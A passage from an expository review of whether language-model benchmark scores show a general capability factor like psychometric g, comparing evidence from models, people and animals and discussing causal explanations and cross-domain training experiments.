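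| Analysis | Adjustment | Average correlation before | After | First component's share of total variance before | After | Part of the original correlation associated with size or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Parameter count | 0.64 | 0.48 | 62% | 49% | about half |
| Krakauer | Release date | about 0.88 | 0.71 | 90% | 77% | about two-thirds |

Some of the remaining correlation probably comes from date and size. Top scores on tests of general knowledge and graduate-level science followed S-shaped curves over time, so adjusting for date with a straight line removes only part of the trend. Release date also can't account for differences between models a company releases together. In March 2024, for example, Anthropic released three versions of Claude 3 at different sizes and prices, and the largest did better than the smallest across the benchmarks.

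### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer argues that the general factor strengthened while every developer was building larger versions of much the same design, because models then differed mainly in how far they had progressed, and that it weakened as developers began to specialise. The weakening was especially marked after the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The evidence comes from analysing each period separately, using four of the five benchmarks above and leaving out graduate-level science.

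| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The first and last periods have too few models to support any conclusion. Three models can produce only two components, so the first must account for at least half the variance. In Krakauer's shuffled data, seven models on four unrelated benchmarks gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a figure that high more often. The 64% in the reasoning period is therefore compatible with a weak general factor, a fairly strong one or none.

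Krakauer also points to a second component in that period with a variance of 1.88. This cannot be right, because the first component's variance is 2.56 (64% of 4) and the two add up to more than the total of 4. The figures for the other periods are too large by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models, and correcting the 1.88 for the same error gives 1.41. Krakauer accepts that four models cannot confirm a second factor.

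The comparison between the two middle periods is better, but still weak. A single correlation of 0.73 from seven models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.96, and one of 0.90 from eight models has an interval from 0.53 to 0.98. Averaging six correlations reduces this uncertainty less than averaging six independent ones would, because they all come from the same few models.

Krakauer replies that the decline must reflect real specialisation, because models within a period are too close in time for the trend to matter. But the earlier period lasts 13 months, and Krakauer estimates that scores on competition mathematics rose by 34 points a year, which alone would spread the scores by about 37 points. The later period lasts at most six months, so its models probably cover a narrower range of ability, which by itself lowers correlations. The average score across the five benchmarks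 also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and a benchmark on which most models do well cannot separate them clearly.

The results are much steadier when models are added one at a time in order of release. On the four benchmarks, the first component's share never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. On the five benchmarks, the component's weights shifted most when DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, by an angle of 6.4 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, so the weights before and after are almost the same. Krakauer nevertheless calls this shift "The Great Rotation" and considers it the most consequential result.

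### Why removing the factor creates negative correlations

Krakauer's other argument for specialisation is that, once the general factor is accounted for, models that are stronger in one ability tend to be weaker in another. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs between knowledge and programming, and between school arithmetic and competition mathematics.

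An average close to −0.24 would appear whether or not there were any trade-offs. When a first component weights *K* tests equally, removing it means subtracting a model's average standardised score from each of its scores:

remainder on a test = score on that test − the model's average score

For every model, the *K* remainders must add up to zero. A model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on at least one other, even if it is the best model in the world on all of them. Because the sum of the remainders is always zero, its variance is also zero. If each remainder has variance *v* and the average covariance between two remainders is *c*, then

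0 = *Kv* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c*

The average correlation is *c*/*v*, so

average correlation = −1/(*K* − 1)

With two tests, the remainders correlate at exactly −1. The average correlation is −0.33 with four tests and −0.25 with five. Krakauer's five weights range only from 0.44 to 0.46, so the formula applies almost exactly and accounts for the reported −0.24, which is therefore not evidence of trade-offs. The same problem affects Krakauer's finding that four of the six pairs in the smaller battery stayed negative in both middle periods, because with four tests most pairs will usually be negative.

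Pairs far from −0.25 are more informative. The remaining correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. Krakauer interprets these pairs as separate groups, one for reasoning and one for carrying out procedures. The pairs may instead differ only in difficulty. School arithmetic and programming are easier, so a middling model can do well on them while still doing badly on the other two. Further progress then shows up mostly on the harder pair, which would produce the same two groups even if every model had only one underlying ability.

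The date-adjusted scores are a better test of trade-offs because the adjustment does not force any correlation to be negative. The weakest correlation among them, between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, is still 0.47. Models that were unusually good at one for their release date therefore tended to be good at the other. Some models may still sacrifice one skill for another, but to show this, researchers would need to find that training for one lowered scores on the other.

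### Confounds or causes?

A confound is an outside influence that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other, as age does for vocabulary and shoe size. Kearns treats model size as a confound when calling the general factor illusory. But something that improves performance on every test is what researchers look for when they study general ability. Researchers who found that *G* correlates with brain size across primates took this as evidence about what *G* is, and did not first control for brain size.

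Model size is probably a cause of general capability, because developers can change it and observe the effect. As Kearns describes, language models get smoothly better at predicting text as developers increase parameters, training data and computing power in the right proportions. Leaderboard data cannot establish that size causes improvement, since the groups that train the largest models may also have the best data and methods. Release date is only a proxy for everything that developers changed over the years, including size, data and training methods.

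Whether to adjust for size and release date therefore depends on the question. They explain much of why a 2025 model beats a 2020 model at almost everything, so an account of that gap should include them. Adjusting for them makes sense when the question is whether similar models also differ in general ability, just as psychologists compare children of the same age. The adjusted average correlations of 0.48 and 0.71 suggest that they do, and both are above the human average of about 0.30. The adjusted correlations may still be too high, because neither analysis adjusts for size, date and shared ancestry together.

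## Whether a strong factor means that a model is broadly able

The word "general" has two meanings. Psychologists call a factor general when subjects rank in much the same order from one test to the next. In everyday speech, a person or machine with general ability can do many kinds of task. Factor analysis measures only the ordering, so a set of models can show a very strong factor even if they all fail at the same tasks.

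### Rank order and breadth

Suppose three made-up models take five tests, with scores in percent.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Programming | Counting objects in a picture | Following an arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 60 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 80 | 6 | 3 |

Model B's score is always halfway between the other two, so all ten correlations between tests are exactly 1 and the first component accounts for 100% of total variance. Yet none of the models can count objects or follow an arrow. The analysis doesn't show this because standardising subtracts each test's mean, which removes the information about how hard the test was. If all three models had scored zero on counting, the test would have had no variance and the analyst would have had to drop it. Ilić did something similar by excluding tests on which many models did no better than guessing.

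Models can also be broadly able without their scores showing a general factor. For example, three models might all score between 90% and 95% on every test, but rank in a different order each time.

### Measuring breadth in one individual

The metric in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* describes a single agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine. It needs a scale of difficulty for the tasks, such as the number of steps in a maze. If ψ(*h*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, then

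capability = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

spread = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

A perfectly general agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, so its spread is zero. Normalised generality runs from −1 to +1. The table shows three agents that each solve half of a set of tasks whose difficulties are distributed evenly from 0 to 10.

| Agent solves | Capability | ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* | Spread | Normalised generality |
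|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

The agent in the middle row might know half the subjects thoroughly and nothing about the rest. The metric detects this kind of specialisation without anyone first dividing the tasks into subjects. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. One scores above zero on every task, which makes it look general, but it gets every problem in one subject wrong, however easy. The other scores zero on two tasks but is consistently good at easy problems, so the metric rates it as more general.

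They then applied the metric to people, animals and machines. Among 496 people who solved mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. Two programs for continuing letter series had high capability because they could solve difficult series built on arithmetic progressions. But they were less general than most of the 48 people tested, because they failed easy series built on other patterns. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 earlier ones. Their average normalised generality was only 0.28, because their success depended little on how many smells they had to remember.

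In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) asked whether the AI methods that perform best are also the most general. In the later study, the correlation between capability and generality was between −0.2 and 0.2 in nine of 13 comparisons, four of which included no machines. More capable agents were therefore not reliably broader or narrower than less capable ones.

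Some of the high generality scores are weaker evidence of breadth than they seem. Five tests of physical reasoning given to 53 orangutans had no independent scale of difficulty, so the researchers turned each test into a series of pass marks based on the group's results. An orangutan that clears a high mark has automatically cleared the lower ones, so its success rate must fall as difficulty rises. Even an orangutan whose rank on each test was random would get a normalised generality of roughly 0.7 or more, so the reported average of 0.74 is not evidence of breadth.

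The choice of difficulty scale also affected the result for 419 programs that classify flowers. One scale gave a correlation of −0.32 between capability and generality, and another gave 0.11.

### Basic tasks and the general capability factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, published in March 2026 by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, studies the general capability factor alongside simpler tasks. All ten of its benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on the single factor, which accounts for 75% of total variance among 156 models. The researchers then gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, a set of tests called NeuroCognition, adapted from three that psychologists use with people:

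- In Raven's matrices, the model works out which item completes a three-by-three grid of patterns.
- In a search task, it opens boxes to find hidden tokens, without returning to boxes it should know are empty.
- In a card-sorting task, it matches cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape. The rule changes without warning after five correct matches in a row.

When the tasks were in text, the best models matched or beat the human volunteers, though there were only nine to eleven volunteers. The models had much more trouble with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on the search task when given only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when also given a text description. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs. People did about equally well with text and pictures. They mainly struggled to remember which boxes they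 had opened, and a record of past moves raised their average from 0.90 to 0.98. The models always had that record, but several still scored near zero on the hard picture version.

Across the ten models, overall scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, which Haznitrama and colleagues used as a stand-in for the general factor. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the same average. With only ten models, both estimates are imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 0.50 to 0.97 and −0.57 to 0.68, respectively, so the factor may predict visual reasoning poorly or moderately well.

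Most of the models also differed from people in which versions of the tasks were hard for them. The rank correlation between two people's orders of difficulty was typically 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as well, at 0.72 and 0.79, but for the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative. This complicates any measure of generality, because a model that fails tasks people find easy and solves ones they find hard will look specialised on a human scale of difficulty, even if its results are consistent on a different scale.

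### Failures that the leading models share

Newer models are much better at such tasks but still make some of the same kinds of mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19%.

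Some of the drop occurs because even rare errors add up over sixteen attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, and if its errors were random, it would get all sixteen right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, because its errors recurred on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every attempt, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

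Different models also tend to fail the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although they rarely failed the other three. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, every model tested failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions.

Kelly and colleagues report category scores that are a real example of the pattern in the three-model table. They divide the questions into mathematics and algorithms, reasoning and language, spatial tasks, and vision. Across the 18 models, reliability scores in the four categories correlate with one another at 0.77 to 0.98, and the first component accounts for about 90% of total variance by the variance-share formula. The sample runs from small, cheap models to the most capable ones, which partly explains the high correlations. Yet all 18 models did worse on vision than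 on mathematics, and mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its reliability from 55% to 97.5% in mathematics but only from 67% to 70% in vision. People, by contrast, were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

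These results exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. This also favours questions that exploit weaknesses common to many models. The selection matters less for comparing the models, since 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions.

### Intelligence or achievement

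Even a model that did well on every kind of test might owe its scores to practice. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines intelligence as the maximum capacity to achieve new goals, and achievement as what someone has learned in a particular area through teaching or practice. Practice can greatly improve performance on a task without making anyone more intelligent. After about 250 hours of training, two students could repeat 68 and 82 digits from memory, compared with about seven for a typical adult. In other research, training people to remember digits did not help them remember letters. Because developers often train models on material similar to the tests, Gignac and Szodorai conclude that there is better evidence for "artificial achievement" than for artificial intelligence.

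Ilić and Gignac therefore call the strong factor they found in 591 models "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Correlations cannot settle that question, because measures of achievement also correlate with one another. Four of Spearman's six original measures, for example, were pupils' rankings in school subjects. Ilić and Gignac also avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" because their battery had no spatial tests.

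Evidence from new problems is more useful, and there is far more of it now than in 2024. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question in mathematics. A model cannot have learned a new result from its training data, so at least in mathematics, practice on the same questions cannot explain all of the success. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that current systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. But success on new problems in one field does not show that a model is broadly able, and leading models still miscount objects in pictures.

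Gignac and Szodorai define artificial general intelligence by the variance that systems' scores on different tasks share, rather than by a human level of ability, so their definition does not require breadth either. The three models in the made-up table would show artificial general intelligence by this definition, although none of them can count.

### Which tasks should count

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. In their view, intelligence tests assume that some fixed set of tasks captures what matters and that a real inner property explains success on them. They doubt both assumptions and argue that generality requires neither. They imagine three engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains it on only two of the sports, and it fails at the other. Another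 looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three, but the sports make incompatible demands. The third engineer aims for good performance across all three sports and succeeds.

The argument for measuring breadth directly is sound, but the proposed measures have problems. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance across tasks, then point out that two models with the same average can have very different strengths. They go on to adopt a version of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' metric, but change the formula for spread to

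spread² = ∫ (*h* − mean difficulty of solved tasks)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

This measures how widely the solved tasks are spread around their own average difficulty. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and one that solves only tasks of difficulty 5 to 10 both get a spread of 3.2. The original formula gives them 0 and 7.1, so it is better at separating a generalist from an agent that fails all the easy tasks.

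Both measures also depend on which tasks researchers include, especially for an animal adapted to one niche. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider a species that can cope with two fairly easy situations but not a harder one, and another that can cope only with the harder one. If brain tissue and energy are limited, the first species is more likely to thrive when all three situations are equally common and rewarding, but the second may do better when the animals nearly always face the harder one. A reasonable way to measure such an animal's breadth is to count how many of the different problems in its own environment it can solve, up to a given difficulty. A rat that remembers dozens of smells but does badly on picture puzzles may be broadly able by that standard, though narrow by a human one.

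However, success in a niche is not enough to show that an animal is broadly able, because it may come from a collection of instincts. Gignac and Szodorai point out that migration helps birds survive but is partly instinctive. An animal would also have to solve unfamiliar problems of the kinds its environment can produce.

Text is the closest thing language models have to a niche, and the best models are broadly able within it. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the top nine models reliably solved 83 to 97% of the text-only families, but 64 to 89% of those that included pictures. People who want a model to read charts or operate a computer by looking at the screen need a standard that includes both text and pictures.

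## What could produce the correlations in animals and in models

Chabris's 2007 "Law of General Intelligence" predicts positive correlations between cognitive scores but doesn't explain them. In the full wording, quoted by Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, the first principal component should also account for "a substantial fraction of the variance", provided that both the tests and the subjects are diverse. The law fits language models well, but it fits cleaner fish and wild striped mice badly. The pattern might have the same cause wherever it appears, or different causes that produce similar correlations. Psychologists have proposed four main kinds of explanation, and a fifth applies mainly to AI.

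### A common cause

Spearman attributed *g* to a single quantity that he called mental energy. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list the later candidates, including processing speed, working memory, brain size and the brain's capacity to rewire itself. They agree that these matter for intelligence, but none is generally accepted as the single cause.

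A common cause can itself have many causes. A commenter on dynomight's *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021), a blog post about factor analysis, compares *g* to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all heat an object, and the heat has the same effects whatever its source. In the same way, thousands of genes could each have a small effect on every mental ability.

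Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the correlations in insects have a common cause, the overall quality of the nervous system. An insect's brain contains few types of cell, so a harmful mutation or virus that affects one type does widespread damage. In animals with more complex brains, they expect a second influence, a system that combines specialised abilities to solve unfamiliar problems. The honeybee data do not test these hypotheses.

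In mice, the leading candidate explanation is working memory, along with the dopamine signalling that supports it in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Kolata, Light and colleagues compared gene activity in 60 mice that had been tested on five learning tasks (*A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance*, 2010). Of about 25,000 genes, at least nine were more active in the better general learners, and three of these are involved in dopamine signalling.

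Wass, Sauce and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, gave 98 mice four learning tasks and found an average correlation of 0.23 between scores on different tasks. They then injected the best and worst general learners with a drug that permanently disables dopamine receptors, and measured how quickly new receptors of one type, D1, appeared. After three days, mice with higher general scores had more new D1 receptors, with a correlation of 0.57 in 20 animals (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.82). There was no such correlation after one day or twelve days. Leaving out the average learners inflated the 0.57 correlation, which would probably be nearer 0.5 in a full sample.

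The direction of cause and effect between D1 receptors and ability is also uncertain. In a second experiment, Wass and colleagues made some mice alternate between two mazes, which forced them to remember their choices in both. Two hours later, these mice had more D1 receptors than mice that had only explored the mazes, so mental effort changes the number of receptors.

In language models, the obvious candidate for explaining the correlations is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, or the better text prediction it makes possible. A model needs some physics to predict the next line of a physics textbook and some programming to predict the next line of a program, so a model that gets better at predicting all its training text should improve at both. Epoch AI points out that early language models, trained to predict largely unfiltered web text, overtook specialised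 programs on many language tasks.

The evidence that compute helps produce the correlations in models is stronger than the evidence that dopamine helps produce them in animals, because developers can add compute and see scores on many benchmarks rise. Compute does not fully explain the correlations, since models' scores still correlate after adjustment for size.

### Many overlapping elements

In the 1910s, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate even when no single ability lies behind them all. Suppose the mind contains *N* independent elements, so that being strong in one says nothing about strength in any other. Each element has a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Test A uses a random fraction *p* of the elements, and test B a random fraction *q*. The scores then have variances of *pN* and *qN*. The tests have about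 *pqN* elements in common, and only these contribute to the covariance, so

correlation = *pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*)

If each test uses a random half of the elements, two tests will correlate at about 0.5. With 1,000 elements, each test uses 500 and shares about half of those with the other test. About 95% of such pairs would correlate at between 0.47 and 0.53. Yet in a battery of eleven such tests, only about one element in 2,048 would contribute to every test.

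The correlations also fit a single-factor model exactly. Each correlation, √(*pq*), equals √*p* × √*q*, so it is the product of one number for each test, as the model requires. That number is the test's loading, the square root of the fraction of elements it uses.

Shalizi simulated a version of this with eleven tests, as in an older edition of the Wechsler scales. Each test used a random number of abilities from a shared pool of 500 and as many as 500 of its own, which made 2,766 independent abilities in total. Among 1,000 simulated people, one factor accounted for 47.8% of total variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject a single factor as sufficient (*p* = 0.71). Over 1,000 repetitions with new draws, one factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average.

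Shalizi uses this result to show that even a perfect one-factor fit is not evidence of a common cause. He does not offer the simulation as a realistic model of the mind, and says its main fault is that the factor it produces is too neat. Scores on real intelligence tests, including the Wechsler scales, fail the statistical test that his simulated scores passed.

van der Maas and colleagues describe three other objections, from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few elements. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although they seem to need much the same elements, while some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare the rest, whereas damage to randomly shared elements should weaken them all. These are good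 objections to random sampling, but they leave open the possibility that tests overlap in a more organised way.

A language model's elements might be facts, grammatical patterns and small procedures such as carrying a digit in addition. Benchmarks overlap in the elements they use, since nearly all of them require the model to read a question and draw on general knowledge. But the elements are unlikely to be independent, because a model trained on more text usually acquires more of every kind. Sampling and a common cause therefore probably both contribute to the correlations in models.

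### Abilities that help one another grow

van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. A better short-term memory, for instance, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another. The growth of ability *i* is

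d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities *j*. Here *x*ᵢ is the ability's current level, *a*ᵢ is its growth rate, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Without the second term, each ability follows an S-shaped curve up to its own limit. With it, growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

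so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. The limits averaged 3 and were unrelated to one another, and every *M* was 0.05. Solving the equations for these values gives

*x*ᵢ = (*K*ᵢ + 0.2 × sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

An average ability therefore ends at 12 instead of 3. Every ability depends partly on the sum of the limits, so any two abilities should correlate at 0.51, and the simulated correlations were close to 0.5. One person can have a high sum because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language, so people with the same general score need not share any particular strength.

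In a second simulation, the abilities did not help one another, but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if they had a common cause. Again, the scores correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well. Van der Maas and colleagues note that this version of mutualism is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings, so no one could tell from the correlations which was true, even with unlimited subjects.

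Mutualism can also produce the layered structure of human test scores. When the researchers set *M* to 0.08 within groups of four abilities and 0.02 between groups, the scores had four group factors and a general factor above them. The model's parameters must stay within limits, however. With 16 abilities and equal values of *M*, the abilities grow forever if *M* is above 1/15 (about 0.067).

The best evidence for mutualism comes from child development. A study by Nancy Bayley found almost no correlation between test scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18, but the correlation became high between the ages of 11 and 18. The mutualism model reproduces this pattern because it assumes that a child's starting levels and growth rates do not affect where the abilities end up. The early correlation may also be low because tests for infants measure different things from tests for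 adults.

The equivalent of mutualism in language models is transfer, in which training on one skill improves another. For mutualism to explain the general capability factor, training on most skills would have to improve most others. Researchers can test this directly by training a model on one skill and measuring whether its other skills improve.

### Overlapping executive processes

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a more organised form of sampling. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), they attribute *g* to two kinds of mental process. Executive processes, such as controlling attention, contribute to tests of every kind, although no single process has to contribute to every test. Specialised processes contribute only to tests in their own domain. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022)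 explain that the executive processes make all tests correlate, and the specialised ones make similar tests cluster.

For example, suppose that half the variance on every test comes from executive processes and half from specialised ones. Suppose also that any two tests share half their executive processes, and that two tests in the same domain share half their specialised processes too. Two verbal tests will then correlate at 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. A verbal test and a spatial test will correlate at 0.25, because they share only executive processes.

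Kovacs and Conway simulated scores from a fuller version of the theory. The scores fitted a hierarchical model with a general factor at the top, although the simulation included no general ability. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that, on this view, IQ is an index of several abilities and does not cause any of them. Similarly, a share index summarises the share prices of many companies but does not set them.

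The link between working memory and general learning in mice fits this theory and a common cause equally well. Burkart and colleagues reported that training executive functions raises *g* in rodents, which both theories also predict. The two theories differ mainly over whether there is one such process or several.

On almost every benchmark, a language model also has to understand the instructions, keep track of a long chain of reasoning, and give its answer in the form the grading program accepts. A model that does any of these badly will lose points in every subject, however much it knows.

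### Training for every benchmark at once

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could explain the general capability factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. A developer can only raise this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each of many separate abilities. Models still improve at everything because customers want many capabilities and developers pay for them all.

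Circumstances outside the models can produce a strong general factor even if learning one skill doesn't improve any other. Suppose ten developers with very different budgets each divide their money equally among twenty unrelated skills. If budget explains half the variance in each skill, any two skills will correlate at 0.5. The developers' budgets would cause these correlations without any general ability inside the models.

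Animals have no clear equivalent of a developer deciding to improve all of a model's abilities together. Natural selection could favour several abilities in one species, but nobody coordinates them to suit a buyer or a budget. The closest human case is a school that teaches every subject well. Its pupils would outscore those of a bad school in every subject, even if learning one subject didn't help with any other.

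Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores would look roughly the same whether one ability governed everything or the correlations were contingent on what developers chose to work on. It treats the second component in its analysis as slight evidence that they are contingent. Anthropic worked hard on agentic programming but did not do similar work on mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is perhaps stronger evidence, since they would need such data less if one ability governed everything. But developers might buy specialised data and still get a lot of transfer from it to other tasks.

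Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual they could not have been trained for, to see whether the scores follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the factor look less general than it is.

### Why correlations cannot decide

The arithmetic above gives a correlation of about 0.5 for random halves of many elements, for mutual help between abilities and for unequal budgets. A common cause can produce the same correlation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to intervene by changing one thing and seeing what else changes.

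| Explanation | Effect on other skills of training one skill | Another informative intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | None, unless the training strengthens the cause itself | Strengthening the cause should improve every skill |
| Sampling | Improvement in skills that use the same elements | Removing an element should harm only the skills that use it |
| Mutualism | Gradual improvement in most skills | Preventing skills from helping one another should weaken the correlations |
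| Process overlap | Improvement mainly in similar skills, and more widely if executive processes improve | Strengthening an executive process should improve many kinds of skill |
| Breadth of investment | None | Ending work on one skill should halt only that skill |

Interventions can also reveal asymmetries that a correlation can't, because a correlation is the same in both directions. For example, learning logic might help a great deal with mathematics even if learning mathematics hardly helps with logic.

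### Breeding experiments in mice

Breeding is one way to intervene on an animal's abilities. In *Selection of Mice for Object Permanence Cognitive Task Solution* (Perepelkina and Poletaeva, 2022), the researchers bred mice for five generations based on their performance on one task. To escape from a brightly lit box into a dark compartment, a mouse had to remove a plug blocking an underpass. They bred one strain from mice that removed the plug quickly and another from mice that failed to remove it within four minutes.

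Compared with the first generation, more fifth-generation mice could solve the problem in the first strain, and fewer could in the second. The first strain also ate more of an unfamiliar food. More of its mice were faster the second time they met the plug, which Perepelkina and Poletaeva cautiously interpret as better working memory.

Boldness could explain much of this. The successful strain went through the underpass sooner even when it was open. In the fifth generation, these mice also froze less often when given new food in an unfamiliar arena (about 1.5 times, compared with 6.7 in the other strain). Perepelkina and Poletaeva did not give the two strains a varied set of tests, so the experiment cannot show whether breeding changed *g*.

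They also cite mice that other researchers had bred for how well they learned to fear a signal. Those strains did not differ in a water maze, which tests spatial learning. This seems to be only weak evidence against a common cause, because the expected difference was small. In Wass and colleagues' 98 mice, a task based on avoiding something unpleasant correlated at 0.21 with the water maze. If the genetic correlation is similar and both traits are equally heritable, breeding that changed fear learning by one standard deviation would change maze learning by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

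### Training a model in one domain

Similar experiments are much easier with language models, because researchers can copy one model and train each copy on a different subject. Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful kinds of response more likely.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came from 36 types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

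| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every copy improved on every test, as we would expect in the deep world, but the amount of transfer depended heavily on the test. Training in another domain improved mathematics scores by 71 to 94% as much as training on mathematics did. The figures were 33 to 68% for science, 5 to 17% for logic and 9 to 14% for puzzles.

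Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics before these experiments, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out what it had learned. That is more plausible than the idea that practice on problems about liars teaches algebra. Some of the gains may not reflect improvement in the subject being tested. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, but the model started at only 8 to 11%. It must often have failed to give an answer the grader could accept. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still below guessing, so this gain could come entirely from giving more usable answers. That would fit process overlap theory better than it would fit mutual help between mathematics and science.

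Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took more care over this problem. They trained each model until its accuracy stopped rising, and ran the experiment on both a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model that was better at following instructions from the start. Using 3,000 problems from each of six domains, they found that performance in mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other domains. Performance in logic, predicting what a program will output, and answering questions about tables improved meaningfully only with training in the same domain. The pattern was similar in both models.

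Other experiments have found unexpected transfer between domains. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra by 21.8% and a group of cognition tasks by 13.1%, although the model improved little at the games themselves. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised the average puzzle score from 9.07% to 24.08% but made the model worse at programming. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other areas in only some of them. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the models differed in much more than their mathematics training.

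The same training can have opposite effects on two models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table gives six of the results, in percent.

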